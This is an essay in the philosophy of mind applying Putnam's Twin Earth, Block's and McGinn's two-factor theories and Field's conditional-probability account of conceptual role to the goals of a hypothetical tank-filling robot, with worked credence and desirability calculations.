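# Two-factor theories of content applied to the goals of AI systems

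## Why goals seem to have two kinds of content

Two-factor theories in the philosophy of mind and language hold that a thought's meaning has two parts. One part is the thought's role inside the thinker, which includes what prompts it, what the thinker infers from it, and which decisions it affects. The other part is what the thought refers to in the world. Hartry Field, Colin McGinn and Ned Block developed versions of the idea in the late 1970s and the 1980s, mostly for beliefs and sentences. But goals are about things too, so if an AI system has goals, we can ask whether those goals also have two parts, and which part people mean when they say what the system is trying to do.

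### Some definitions

The *content* of a state is what the state is about or represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* uses "content" as a rough synonym for "meaning" and applies it to desires, fears, intentions and wishes as well as beliefs. Its example is the belief that water is a liquid at room temperature, whose content is that a certain substance has a certain property under certain conditions. The belief is true if the substance has that property under those conditions. The *referent* of a representation is the thing, kind or property in the world that it stands for, so the referent of "water" is water.

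Content is separate from the attitude someone takes to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* points out that people can take different attitudes to the same content, as when one person fears that it will rain and another hopes it will.

A *goal state* is an internal state that steers an agent's choices toward some outcome, whether or not it counts as a desire in the human sense. Many philosophers already use the word "desire" in a similar way. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes a fairly technical use on which a desire is any mental state that motivates. Such states differ from beliefs in their "direction of fit", an idea that Kissine explains through the philosopher John Searle. When a belief doesn't match the world, the fault lies with the believer, but when a desire doesn't match, the fault lies with the world, at least from the agent's point of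 view.

A belief has a truth condition, and a goal has a *satisfaction condition*, which is how the world must be for the agent to achieve it. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends what she calls the standard view, that a desire that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p* obtains. One objection is that this view is too coarse, since someone who wants a drink of water probably doesn't want it out of a puddle. The view is still good enough to start with, but the difficulty will be in identifying *p*, which we must know before we can tell whether an agent has achieved its goal.

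### The same thing under two names

In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) bases the distinction between two kinds of content partly on the basic fact that how people represent a thing can affect what they think and do about it.

Cicero and Tully are the same Roman orator. Someone who knows that Cicero orates, but has never learned that Cicero is Tully, can't make any use of the fact that Tully orates. (Desires can split in the same way: a person might long to meet Cicero and not care about meeting Tully.)

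Block's other example uses the word "I", which is an indexical, a word whose referent depends on who says it and when. If Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", both thoughts concern the same man and the same car. The first will make him jump, but the second might not, because he might have forgotten that he is Ned Block.

Suppose two strangers on different streets each think "I am in danger of being run over". Their thoughts are about different people, yet both glance at the traffic and leap aside. Sorting thoughts purely by what they refer to is therefore a bad way to predict what people will do, because it groups together some thoughts that produce different behaviour and separates others that produce the same behaviour.

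Block concedes that we can sometimes predict what people will do without knowing how they think of the objects involved. Suppose people tend to avoid wide open spaces however they describe them. Then an observer can predict that Fred will take the city street without knowing whether he thinks of the open space as "Copley Square" or just as "that".

### Twin Earth

The second fact on Block's list is that the meaning of a thought depends on more than what goes on inside the thinker. The argument for it comes from Hilary Putnam. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, went after two assumptions that he thought the whole theory of meaning rested on:

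1. To know what a term means, a speaker only has to be in the right psychological state.
2. The meaning of a term determines its extension, which is the set of things the term is true of.

Both sound harmless. Putnam's claim was that no notion of meaning can satisfy the two together.

In the longer version of the essay, *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam uses "psychological state" in a narrow sense, for a state that doesn't presuppose the existence of any individual besides the subject. Ordinary jealousy isn't narrow, because nobody can be jealous of Smith unless Smith exists. If a speaker's narrow state fixes the meaning of a word, and the meaning fixes the extension, then two speakers in the same narrow state must be using the word for the same things. A single pair of speakers in the same narrow state who use the word for different things would show that these two assumptions can't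 both be true.

Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. The one difference is that the liquid in its lakes and rain, which the inhabitants call "water", is a compound other than H2O, with a long formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell the two liquids apart without chemistry. In 1750, before anyone on either planet had the chemistry, Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth have the same feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" still refers to H2O and his counterpart's refers to XYZ, so the word's extension differs even though their psychological state is the same.

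Putnam appeals to how people teach words like "water" to answer the objection that in 1750 the word was vague enough to cover both liquids. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that water is whatever is *the same liquid* as the stuff in the glass. Whether another sample is the same liquid is a scientific question that may take a long time to settle. An English speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. Much of the case depends on this step, so a reader who thinks that people in 1750 meant only "clear drinkable stuff" will not find Twin Earth convincing.

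The example also has a minor flaw, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Human bodies are mostly water, so the two Oscars can't be duplicates. Putnam's other cases avoid this problem. He says that he can't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech. His word "elm" still refers to elms because he belongs to a community in which some people can tell the two apart.

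Block's version of the Twin Earth case leaves out the chemistry. Two teenage fans, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, are particle-for-particle duplicates, and each thinks "Michael Jackson struts". Each planet has its own Michael Jackson. Suppose the one on Twin Earth can't strut and a stuntman does it for him. Then the fan on Earth has a true thought and her twin has a false one, although nothing relevant differs between their heads. The meaning of a sentence, together with the relevant facts about the world, ought to settle whether it is true. So some part of the meaning must lie outside the fans' heads, and the obvious candidate is who the name refers to.

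### Narrow and wide content

Putnam concludes that meaning cannot both be in the head and determine reference. His slogan was that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", but the argument leaves open which of these two assumptions to drop. Block traces the two-factor approach to this argument. The approach splits meaning into one component that is in the head and another that determines reference.

This gives two notions of content. *Narrow content* is the content, or the part of it, that two internally identical agents must share. *Wide content* depends on what the agent's representations refer to in its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares narrow content to the shape of a penny. If a penny is in somebody's pocket, any exact duplicate of it must have the same shape but needn't be in anybody's pocket.

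The names are slightly misleading, because wide content doesn't include narrow content. "Cicero orates" and "Tully orates" have the same wide content but different narrow contents. The two fans' thoughts share a narrow content but differ in wide content. For Block, narrow content also helps to settle reference, since it determines what the referent would be in given surroundings.

Not everyone accepts this division. Tyler Burge and Robert Stalnaker hold that nearly all content is wide and see little use for the narrow kind. Gabriel Segal doubts that Twin Earth shows any content to be wide, since people once reasoned with the concept of phlogiston and acted on it even though no phlogiston existed to contribute to its content.

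In *Narrow Content and Representation*, Jackson raises a related doubt about what sort of word "water" is. If it applies to any watery stuff, then people on both planets are talking about both liquids, and the supposed difference disappears. If it applies only to *the* kind of stuff that has the watery properties, then it refers to nothing in a universe with two such kinds. Putnam uses "the same liquid as this" to block both readings by tying the word to local samples. But Jackson can account for "local" too. Suppose he and a distant duplicate each believe that there is an apple on their own head. Different apples make the two beliefs true, but Jackson holds that their content is the same because each applies the same condition from a different position. One could treat "the watery stuff around here" the same way.

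The dispute continues, and narrow content in particular has been hard to define. Chalmers (1995), who favours narrow content, admitted in *The Components of Content* that no account of it had yet won wide acceptance. What follows depends only on the two facts being real, whatever theory ends up explaining them.

### From belief to desire

Burge extended Putnam's point about words to mental states, and Egan, in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, describes Burge as taking the thought experiments to cover desires as well as beliefs. If Oscar's belief that water is wet is about H2O because his concept of water refers to H2O, then his desire for water is a desire for H2O, because it uses the same concept.

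Block gives the example of a tour bus with half its passengers from Earth and half from Twin Earth. The Earthlings prefer drinking water to drinking gasoline. The Twin Earthlings have no such preference, because they have no concept that refers to water (they prefer their own counterpart of water to gasoline). Yet the two groups don't differ in their genes or in anything that has ever impinged on their bodies. A psychologist would have to explain the variation in preferences by something that made no difference to anyone's nervous system. Block takes this as a reason for psychologists to classify attitudes narrowly too.

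Carruthers, in *Content for psychology*, looks at the behaviour that such desires cause. Two twins each see a glass of clear liquid, think "there is still some water left in that glass", pick it up and drink. They seem to do the same thing, so one explanation should seemingly cover both. A defender of wide content can reply that they do different things, since one drinks water and the other drinks XYZ. Carruthers finds this implausible. On this view, if the water in England and the water in Australia had turned out to be chemically different, Mary in England and Kylie in Australia, each reaching for a glass because she "wanted a drink of water", would have been doing different things for different reasons, and nobody could have known it before the chemists did. That seems a fair objection to explaining behaviour by wide content, but it doesn't show that the two women would have wanted the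 same liquid.

Neither Block nor Carruthers draws the following inference from these cases. Suppose the Earth twin spends an afternoon on Twin Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that such a trip would not change what her thoughts are about, at least immediately. She is thirsty and wants what she calls water, and someone hands her a glass of XYZ. She drinks it and her thirst goes away. If the content of her desire is wide, she did not get what she wanted, and she will never notice. Some people will accept that, while others will say it proves that she only ever wanted something to quench her thirst. Either way, the state that made her reach for the glass differs from the condition that would satisfy it, and examining her brain alone would not reveal the difference.

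This won't happen with every goal. In *Twin-Earthability and Internalism*, Chalmers contrasts "water" with "zero", which refers to the same thing for both twins. A goal of bringing some count to zero might still vary with what the agent is counting, but "zero" would refer to the same number.

### The tank robot

In a hypothetical case, engineers at plant A train a robot to keep a tank full of a certain liquid. The robot can't see the liquid, but it has a sensor in the tank, and in plant A the liquid that triggers the sensor is water. When the level drops and the sensor stops firing, the robot opens a valve until the sensor fires again. By the end of training it does this reliably, and an internal goal state guides its choices about the valve.

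Plant B has a robot that is internally identical, down to the last number in its network, with the same training and the same sensor readings in the same order. But the pipes in plant B carry a coolant instead of water, and the coolant triggers the same kind of sensor in the same way. Neither robot has ever come across the liquid in the other's plant.

The robots are easier to duplicate than the people in Putnam's case. Nobody will ever produce two Oscars, but engineers can copy a trained network exactly, and the robots needn't contain any water. However, Putnam's argument may not apply to them as clearly, because it relied on what speakers intend when they point at a glass and, in the case of elms, on there being experts to defer to. The robots don't speak, and it isn't obvious that either has anything like the thought "the same liquid as this".

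Each robot's goal could be described in three ways. The first robot's goal may be a tank full of water and the second's a tank full of coolant. They may instead share a goal, a tank full of whatever triggers the sensor. Or each may only want the sensor to fire, which holding a wet rag against it would achieve. While the robots stay where they are, all three descriptions predict the same movements of the valve. If someone moves the robot from plant A to plant B overnight, in the morning it will find the tank low, open the valve and fill the tank with coolant. Whether it has then achieved its goal depends on which of these goals it has.

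## How McGinn and Block combine role and reference

McGinn and Block both combine an internal role with an external referent, but they describe the combination differently. Applying either version to the tank robots' goals requires one more distinction.

### McGinn's ordered pair

McGinn published his version in the essay *The Structure of Content* (1982). It assumes that believers have internal representations. Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, explains why McGinn thought these representations call for two theories. They help to produce behaviour, so one theory has to explain their role in the workings of the creature that has them. They also purport to stand for things outside the creature, so a second theory has to explain what they refer to.

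McGinn combines the two as an ordered pair, ⟨R, C⟩, where R is a theory of reference and C is a theory of conceptual role. The content of any particular belief is then a pair as well, consisting of a truth condition and a conceptual role. For Oscar's belief that water is wet, and his twin's matching belief, the pairs would be:

- Oscar: ⟨H2O is wet, role *r*⟩
- Twin Oscar: ⟨XYZ is wet, role *r*⟩

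With "Cicero orates" and "Tully orates" it is the other way round: the truth condition stays the same and the role changes.

McGinn thought that neither role nor reference determines the other. Toribio (1997), in *Twin Pleas*, quotes him as saying that the two aspects of a representation "must be mutually independent". He therefore wanted two separate theories. One would derive a sentence's truth condition from what its words refer to, much like the logician Alfred Tarski's theory of truth. The other would derive the sentence's role from the roles of its words, and here McGinn had in mind something like Hartry Field's probabilistic account.

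Independence helps with a puzzle about sentences like "Cicero is Tully". People can be surprised to learn that Cicero is Tully, yet many philosophers think the sentence could not have been false, since there was only ever one man. McGinn can explain the surprise by the names' different roles and the necessity by their shared referent.

The drawback is that no single thing both has a truth value and is responsible for how the thinker reasons. Philosophers often expect propositions to do both, and McGinn accepts in a footnote that no such propositions exist. Toribio also objects that psychologists need to explain why the behaviour that people's representations prompt is generally successful, which she thinks they can't do if the two factors are independent. That may be too strong. The engineers in plant A can explain why the robot keeps its tank full by pointing to the pipes, the sensor and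 the training, and treating content as an ordered pair doesn't prevent this.

### Block's two determinants

Block's theory has the same two parts, but he is more careful about what he calls them. He describes narrow and wide meaning as "aspects or perhaps only determinants of meaning", and denies that they are two kinds of meaning. A rectangle's length and width together determine its area, but neither is a kind of area. Similarly, on Block's view, a conceptual role can help determine what a sentence means without itself being a meaning.

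He also states the theory simply, as a conjunctive claim about each sentence, that it has a certain conceptual role and certain truth conditions.

Senor sees a difference between McGinn and Block on whether reference alone can supply a truth condition. McGinn holds that it can, but Senor isn't sure Block thinks either factor could do this without the other. The difference is probably small, since truth conditions are the second conjunct in Block's formulation, and both men think there is more to content than a truth condition.

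Block says the exact nature of the external factor doesn't matter for his purposes, and he concentrates on the internal one. A representation's conceptual role is its causal role in reasoning and deliberation, including how it combines with other representations to mediate between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs. Conceptual role therefore excludes many of the representation's causes and effects. Block compares it to the "culinary role" of herring, which covers only the causes and effects of herring that involve human dining. If herring amuse penguins, that is part of their total causal role but not of their culinary role.

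Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, gives the example of happy thoughts that might boost someone's immune system, an effect that would not be part of what the thoughts mean. He also counts the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances toward its conceptual role. The tank robot's conceptual roles would therefore include what it would do if the valve jammed, even if the valve never jams.

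Block's main illustration is an arrow. Suppose that a system's internal language contains the sentence "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". The arrow expresses "if … then" (strictly, the material conditional of logic) if, other things being equal, the sentence has effects like these:

1. Together with "FELIX IS A CAT", it tends to make the system write down "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL".
2. Together with "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL", it tends to stop the system from writing "FELIX IS A CAT" and to make it write "FELIX IS NOT A CAT".
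3. Together with the question "IS FELIX AN ANIMAL?", it tends to start a search for "FELIX IS A CAT".

An engineer could check all of this without knowing what a cat is. The third effect is the most interesting for goals because it concerns what the system looks for rather than what it concludes. A planner does something similar when it works backwards from an outcome to the steps that would produce it.

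The arrow is an easy case because a logical word doesn't obviously stand for anything. With a word like "tiger", the first difficulty is deciding which inferences count. Suppose one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't, or they even disagree about whether a tiger is an animal. Does the word have the same role for both? Block calls this the crucial question for his theory and has no rule for answering it. He suspects that a scientific account would replace "same meaning" and "different meaning" with degrees of similarity.

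The problem doesn't affect the tank robots, because exact copies have the same roles however roles are counted. It would affect a comparison between one of the robots and a differently trained successor.

The role of "tiger" also doesn't tell us that the word refers to tigers. The philosopher Jerry Fodor mocked theories that derive meaning from symbol manipulation alone. If "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" meant an instruction to look up a certain sentence in the New York Public Library, he said, it wouldn't be a question about Napoleon. Block agrees that procedures can't determine what a sentence is about, but his theory doesn't require them to, because the referential factor does.

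Block calls this account "more of a framework for a theory than a theory" and himself "far from a true believer". Senor groups Brian Loar's 1982 version with McGinn's and Block's, but Loar was more cautious about how much conceptual role could explain. According to Block, Loar used it only for the language of thought, if there is one, and explained the meaning of spoken language through the mental states of speakers. This restriction wouldn't affect how the theory applies to a robot that doesn't speak.

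### The fallacy of subtraction

Fodor once accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction". He objected that Block takes away meaning's relation to the world and its social side, then assumes that what is left is still semantic, when perhaps nothing semantic is left. Block accepts that there is such a fallacy, since subtracting the property of being coloured from redness does not leave colourless redness.

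However, he thinks the charge against him is only about wording. His view requires only that conceptual role be a distinct feature of language that a full theory of meaning has to describe. Anyone who dislikes the phrase "narrow meaning" can say "narrow determinant of meaning" instead.

Block thinks the internal factor can be called "semantic" because it helps determine what a word would refer to in given surroundings. He compares it to the movement of a fist when one person hits another. The attacker could have made the same movement in an empty room without hitting anyone, but the movement still belongs in an account of the hitting.

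Block's answer seems good enough for beliefs, but the choice of words matters more for goals. Saying that the two tank robots have "the same narrow goal" suggests that both are after the same outcome. Block's argument supports only the weaker claim that the robots share something that helps determine what each of them is after.

### Harman's longer roles

The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that conceptual role alone could account for content if theorists stopped defining it too narrowly. The University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics* includes his statement that functional role involves relations to things in the world, "including things in the past and future". On this view, a concept is the concept of red partly because it is used in perceiving red objects. Block calls such roles "long-armed" and his own "short-armed", because his begin roughly where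 signals leave the sense organs and end roughly where signals reach the muscles.

Block argues that the difference is very small. Suppose an astronaut from Earth lands in a sea on Twin Earth and radios home, "Surrounded by water." At that moment the astronaut's word "water" is connected, through perception and action, to XYZ. If those connections fix its meaning, the message is true. But Harman agrees with Putnam that the message is false, so he says the meaning depends on the *normal* context, that is, on the stuff the astronaut normally uses the word for.

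Similarly, to explain how a person who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to elms, Harman includes in that person's conceptual role the role that "elm" plays in the minds of experts. Block points out that people can refer to Aristotle after overhearing a conversation they mostly misunderstood, and asks whether the role would then have to run from speaker to speaker all the way back to ancient Greece.

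Block suspects that Harman is rebuilding a theory of reference and calling it conceptual role. If someone were to "chop off" the part of Harman's conceptual role that lies outside the skin, Block's short-armed role would remain, and the part removed would look like a familiar theory of reference. The two theories would then differ only in how they divide the same material.

In reply, Harman accepts that a person and a Twin Earth duplicate share narrow states, but he doubts that anyone can understand those states on their own. To show why, he describes a simple device with three possible inputs, A, B and C. A leads to output X, C leads to output Y, and B does nothing. This internal description is complete, but no one could tell from it what is going on. The device is the control for an air conditioner. A normally results from a temperature above 72 degrees Fahrenheit and C from one below 68.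 Output X switches the cooling on, and Y switches it off.

Harman makes a related point about radios. Some of the currents in a radio are only leaks, and an engineer can't tell which ones without knowing that the radio is there to pick up broadcasts. Similarly, a theorist can't pick out the conceptual roles in a brain without knowing what the brain is doing in its environment. If Harman is right, Block can limit conceptual roles to what happens inside the skin only because he has already considered how the brain relates to the world outside it.

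This seems right about how people come to understand a system. The engineers know which signal in the tank robot is a reading of the liquid's level because they know where they put the sensor. But once they have understood the whole, they could still separate the two factors by describing the robot's internal workings in one document and the plumbing in another. The first document would serve for both plants. Harman's version doesn't need a separate internal part, but the two-part description is more convenient for comparing duplicates in different surroundings.

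### From beliefs to goals

Neither version is limited to beliefs. Block includes decision making in conceptual role, and Harman also wants to explain the content of desires, hopes and fears. There is also a precedent in ethics, where Sinclair argues in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* that the most plausible theory of this type for moral concepts uses only narrow roles, which include connections to desire-like states that motivate people.

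"The role of a goal" could mean two things. A robot might have the goal that its tank be full of water, and it might also believe that its tank is full of water. These states have the same content but different effects. The goal makes the robot look for ways to fill the tank, whereas the belief makes it leave the valve alone. We can call the role that makes a state a goal rather than a belief its *attitude role*.

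The *content role* makes the state about water in a full tank and not, say, the temperature of the room. The state's component representations play this role wherever they occur, in both goals and beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates conceptual roles with the concept of a vixen. Having the concept means, roughly, being prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. Someone who wants to photograph a vixen relies on the same inferences as someone who believes that a vixen lives under the shed. On learning that a female fox is nearby, the first person will infer that a vixen is nearby and fetch a camera.

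Harman gives a good reason for locating content in the component representations. The belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola has a clear content, but hardly anyone has ever held it, and it has no regular function in anybody's thinking. Its content must come from the concepts in it, which do have regular functions.

McGinn's later essay *Forms of Analysis* separates attitude from content in a similar way. He considers the analysis that to believe something is to assent to an internal sentence that means it, which makes assent and meaning separate elements. He adds that the two must be connected, since a traveller who accepts what the locals say without understanding it does not thereby share their beliefs. The essay is about belief, but the analysis also applies to goals if "pursues" replaces "assents to".

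For a goal, the second member of McGinn's ordered pair should therefore be the content role alone. If it also included the attitude role, the goal of having a full tank and the belief that the tank is full would differ in content, and we could not say that the robot now believes the same thing it had been trying to bring about.

### The pairs for the two robots

Suppose each robot has an internal representation, W, and uses it in the goal that the tank be full of W. The robot also uses W in a few beliefs, such as that the level of W is low and that opening the valve lets in more W. Let *k* be the content role of "the tank is full of W". Part of *k* is that the robot starts to accept this when the sensor fires and stops accepting it when the sensor stops firing. The robots are identical, so *k* is the same for both. A goal has a satisfaction condition instead of a truth condition, and each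 of the three descriptions of the robots' goals gives a different result.

| What the goal concerns | Robot in plant A | Robot in plant B |
|---|---|---|
| The liquid itself | ⟨the tank is full of water, *k*⟩ | ⟨the tank is full of coolant, *k*⟩ |
| Whatever triggers the sensor | ⟨the tank is full of whatever triggers the sensor, *k*⟩ | ⟨the tank is full of whatever triggers the sensor, *k*⟩ |
| The sensor | ⟨the sensor fires, *k*⟩ | ⟨the sensor fires, *k*⟩ |

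The first row is the Twin Earth result, where the role is shared and the satisfaction conditions differ. But *k* appears in every row, so we can't tell from the content role alone which row is correct.

The table also depends on the robots having beliefs as well as a goal. A simpler robot might have a single state that opens the valve whenever the sensor is quiet. Nothing in it would occur in both a goal and a belief, so there would be little basis for separating its content role from its attitude role. It would be more like Harman's air-conditioner control, and the main question to ask about it would be his question of what the device is for.

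Block could leave the external factor unspecified because he was explaining behaviour, and that explanation doesn't depend on the choice of row while the robots stay in their own plants. The engineers must specify it if they want to know whether a robot has achieved its goal.

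## Field's definition of conceptual role by conditional probability

Hartry Field's 1977 paper "Logic, Meaning, and Conceptual Role" proposed a rule for deciding when two representations have the same role. Block had no such rule. He describes Field's proposal as the one precise version of the two-factor theory, but he doesn't adopt it.

Field's definition uses *credences*, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's credence in A given C, written P(A|C), is how confident the agent is of A on the supposition that C is true. Two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role for an agent if and only if

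P(A|C) = P(B|C) for every sentence C.

Two sentences A and B differ in conceptual role if any supposition would make the agent more confident of one than of the other. For example, if someone who has never learned that Cicero is Tully supposes that Tully orates, she is certain on that supposition that Tully orates, but she may be no surer than before that Cicero does.

Field assigns credences to sentences, and this matters for his test. *Probability and Propositions* describes referentialism, the view that believing something of an object under one name is the same as believing it under another. If credences belonged to beliefs classified this way, "Cicero orates" and "Tully orates" would have to get the same credence, and Field's test could never distinguish them.

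Field defined what it is for two sentences to have the same role, but not what a role is. Block (1993) notes in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* that Field claimed to offer a notion of sameness of meaning, not of meaning itself. An obvious candidate for the role of a sentence A is the function that takes each sentence C to P(A|C), and Block treats roles this way when he discusses the theory.

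Such a function isn't quite a causal role in Block's sense, because it is a pattern of credences, not of causes and effects. Block thinks Field obviously intended a causal account of how new evidence changes degrees of belief, though Field didn't say so explicitly.

### Two sentences about the tank

The tank robots described so far have a single representation, W, for the stuff in the tank. They can't consider whether the liquid that triggers the sensor is water, because they have no second sentence to compare with "the tank is full of W". Suppose that the engineers in plant A give their robot a better model, with a sentence A, "the tank holds water", and a separate sentence B, "the tank holds what triggers the sensor". Other liquids might trigger the sensor, and very pure water might fail to. The robot's credences are:

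| What the tank holds | Credence |
|---|---|
| Water that triggers the sensor (A and B) | 0.90 |
| Water that doesn't trigger it (A only) | 0.02 |
| Something else that triggers it (B only) | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.03 |

Adding up the rows gives P(A) = 0.92 and P(B) = 0.95. The roles therefore differ, because C can be a logical truth, and supposing a logical truth leaves every credence unchanged. The roles would differ even if these totals were equal. If C is B, then P(B|B) = 1, while P(A|B) = 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If C is A, then P(A|A) = 1, while P(B|A) = 0.90/0.92, or about 0.978.

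Although Field's test covers every sentence C, for a single coherent agent it comes down to whether the agent is certain that A is true if and only if B is. If A and B have the same role and the agent gives each some positive credence, then setting C to A shows that P(B|A) = 1, and setting C to B shows that P(A|B) = 1, so the agent gives no credence to one being true without the other. Conversely, if the agent is certain that A and B are both true or both false, then they are equally probable given any C with positive credence. The robot isn't certain of this, because it gives a credence of 0.07 to exactly one of them being true.

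Put like that, the test seems too coarse. Someone can be certain that an animal has a heart if and only if it has kidneys without thinking that "has a heart" means "has kidneys".

The solution is to allow conditions with a credence of 0. The usual formula for conditional credence, P(A|C) = P(A and C)/P(C), is undefined when P(C) is 0, but supposing C may still make sense. For example, if the robot has become certain that water, and only water, triggers the sensor, it gives a credence of 0 to C, "the tank holds coolant that triggers the sensor". Yet on the supposition that C is true, A is plainly false and B is true.

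Some philosophers rebuilt probability theory to allow conditions of zero probability. Karl Popper took conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Robert Stalnaker's 1970 paper "Probability and Conditionals" extended the calculus to such conditions, and Stalnaker called the results "counterfactual probabilities". The dissertation *Absolute Comparative Probabilistic Semantics* places Field in the same line of work as Popper and Stalnaker. If "every sentence C" includes suppositions that the agent has ruled out, A and B keep separate roles even for the robot that is certain they agree. This also brings Field closer to Block, who counts the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances as part of its role.

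### From credence to desirability

Field's definition is about belief and doesn't mention wanting. The extension to goals that follows is neither Field's nor Block's. It uses the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, who measured how welcome the truth of a sentence would be to an agent. The *desirability* of A, written V(A), is the utility that the agent expects given that A is true:

V(A) = Σ P(w|A) U(w), summed over all worlds w.

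A world w is a possibility described in as much detail as the agent's language allows, and U(w) is how much the agent values it. Dietz points out in *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth* that worlds in this sense need not be specific in every respect. The four rows of the table can therefore serve as worlds here.

If A and B have the same role, and each has positive credence, then they must have the same desirability:

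1. Setting C to A shows that P(B|A) = 1.
2. Setting C to B shows that P(A|B) = 1.
3. Any world in which only one of them is true therefore has a credence of 0. So P(A) = P(B), and P(w|A) = P(w|B) for every world w.
4. V(A) and V(B) are then sums of the same terms, so V(A) = V(B).

It follows that a coherent agent that values A and B differently must give them different roles. Suppose the robot assigns a utility of 1 to any world in which the tank holds water and 0 to the others. Then V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947. The robot's expected utility before it learns anything is 0.92. So learning that the tank holds something that triggers the sensor would be good news for the robot, but learning that it holds water would be slightly better.

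Equal desirability doesn't imply the same role. A robot that didn't care what was in the tank would give A and B the same desirability, but their roles would still differ.

Suppose a second robot has the same credences but assigns a utility of 1 to any world in which the tank holds what triggers the sensor. For this robot, V(B) = 1 and V(A) is about 0.978. Its conditional credences match those of the robot that values water, so A and B each have the same role in both robots, even though the robots have different goals. Field's definition therefore describes what the last section called the content role and leaves out the attitude role.

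Adding desirability to the definition, so that two sentences share a role only if they also have the same desirability in combination with every C, would not change which sentences share a role. If A and B have the same credence conditional on every C, the same argument shows that a coherent agent also assigns them the same desirability under every supposition.

When two roles are nearly the same, how much V(A) and V(B) can differ depends on the range of the agent's utilities. If all the utilities lie between 0 and 1, V(A) and V(B) can differ by at most about 0.053 for an agent with these credences. (The limit is 1 − P(A and B)/max(P(A), P(B)), and the robot that values water reaches it.) A wider range allows a larger difference. Suppose that anything other than water that triggers the sensor would ruin the machinery, with a utility of −100. Then V(A) is still 1, but V(B) = (0.90 − 5)/0.95,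 or about −4.3. The credences and therefore the roles haven't changed, so roles that are close enough for most purposes can still be too different when the unlikely cases are very bad.

The derivation also requires credences to add up in the ordinary way, and Field later dropped this requirement for vague sentences. As Dietz explains the later proposal, someone who thinks it may be indefinite whether Alfred is bald can have credences in "Alfred is bald" and "Alfred is not bald" that sum to less than 1. The shortfall measures the degree to which she considers the matter indefinite.

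Dietz uses two worlds to illustrate the kind of function that Field built on. An agent gives one third of its belief to each world and assigns the last third to the pair without dividing it. If one world has a utility of 1 and the other 0, the expected utility could be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, so desirability no longer has a single value. This could come up for the robot because "The tank is full" is vague. But Dietz doubts that such numbers can plausibly be interpreted as degrees of belief. The engineers could also avoid the problem by choosing an exact level that counts as full.

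### One agent at a time

Field's criterion applies only within a single agent because, as Block explains, the probabilities are subjective. Two people have different evidence and opinions, so hardly any of their conditional credences will match exactly.

Conditional probabilities easily separate "cat" from "dog" within one person's thinking, since supposing that Felix is a dog makes her nearly certain that he isn't a cat. But to compare two people this way, we would already have to know that one person's "dog" matches the other's. Block, citing Field's later work, makes a similar point about using "is not a dog" to specify the meaning of "cat". At best, Field's definition gives sameness of meaning within one person.

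Neither difficulty arises for the two tank robots if the engineers in plant B install the same new model. Each sentence then has an obvious counterpart in the other robot, and every conditional credence is the same, so extending Field's test to them seems harmless.

### Holism

Because the definition covers every C, the role of A depends on how A is connected with everything else the agent has an opinion about. The result is *holism*, which Block traces to this feature of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) lists Field's paper among those whose theories lead to holism, and shows how quickly the connections spread with a chain from "squirrel" through "animal" and "koala" to "Australia".

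If any change of belief changes the meaning of every word, a person who stops thinking that dogs are good pets now means something else by "dog", so there is no single claim that she used to accept and now rejects. Two people can't disagree about a single claim either. This is also a problem for psychology, because a generalisation about what thirsty people do when they believe there is water in front of them applies only if many people share that belief.

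Many holists, including Block, reply that similar meanings are good enough. Field's definition supplies numbers to compare, but it isn't obvious how to use them. The largest difference between P(A|C) and P(B|C) is no use as a measure, because it is 1 for any two sentences that the agent thinks might differ in truth value. For example, if C is "the tank holds water that doesn't trigger the sensor", then P(A|C) = 1 and P(B|C) = 0. A sensible measure has to give less weight to unlikely conditions. For comparing two sentences within one agent, the credence that exactly one of them is true would do this, and for A and B it is 0.07.

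Another reply works for agents that learn by *conditioning*: when they learn C, their new credence in A is their old P(A|C). Strict Bayesian agents learn only this way. When the robot learns B, its credence in A rises from 0.92 to 0.947, which was already its value for P(A|B). So we could define roles by the credences the robot had before it received any evidence. Learning would then change the robot's beliefs without changing its roles. This seems a good repair for a robot whose engineers know its initial credences. It helps less with people, who have no identifiable first set of credences, and two agents with different initial credences would still differ in their roles.

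Perhaps no fact determines which changes are changes of role. In *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction*, Carr starts from the view that mental contents are a kind of measurement system for people's dispositions, and argues that the line between a state's content and the attitude toward it is then substantially arbitrary. Theorists should draw the line where it is useful. The engineers could then define roles by the starting credences when they want to track a goal through training, and by the present credences when they want to predict what the robot will do.

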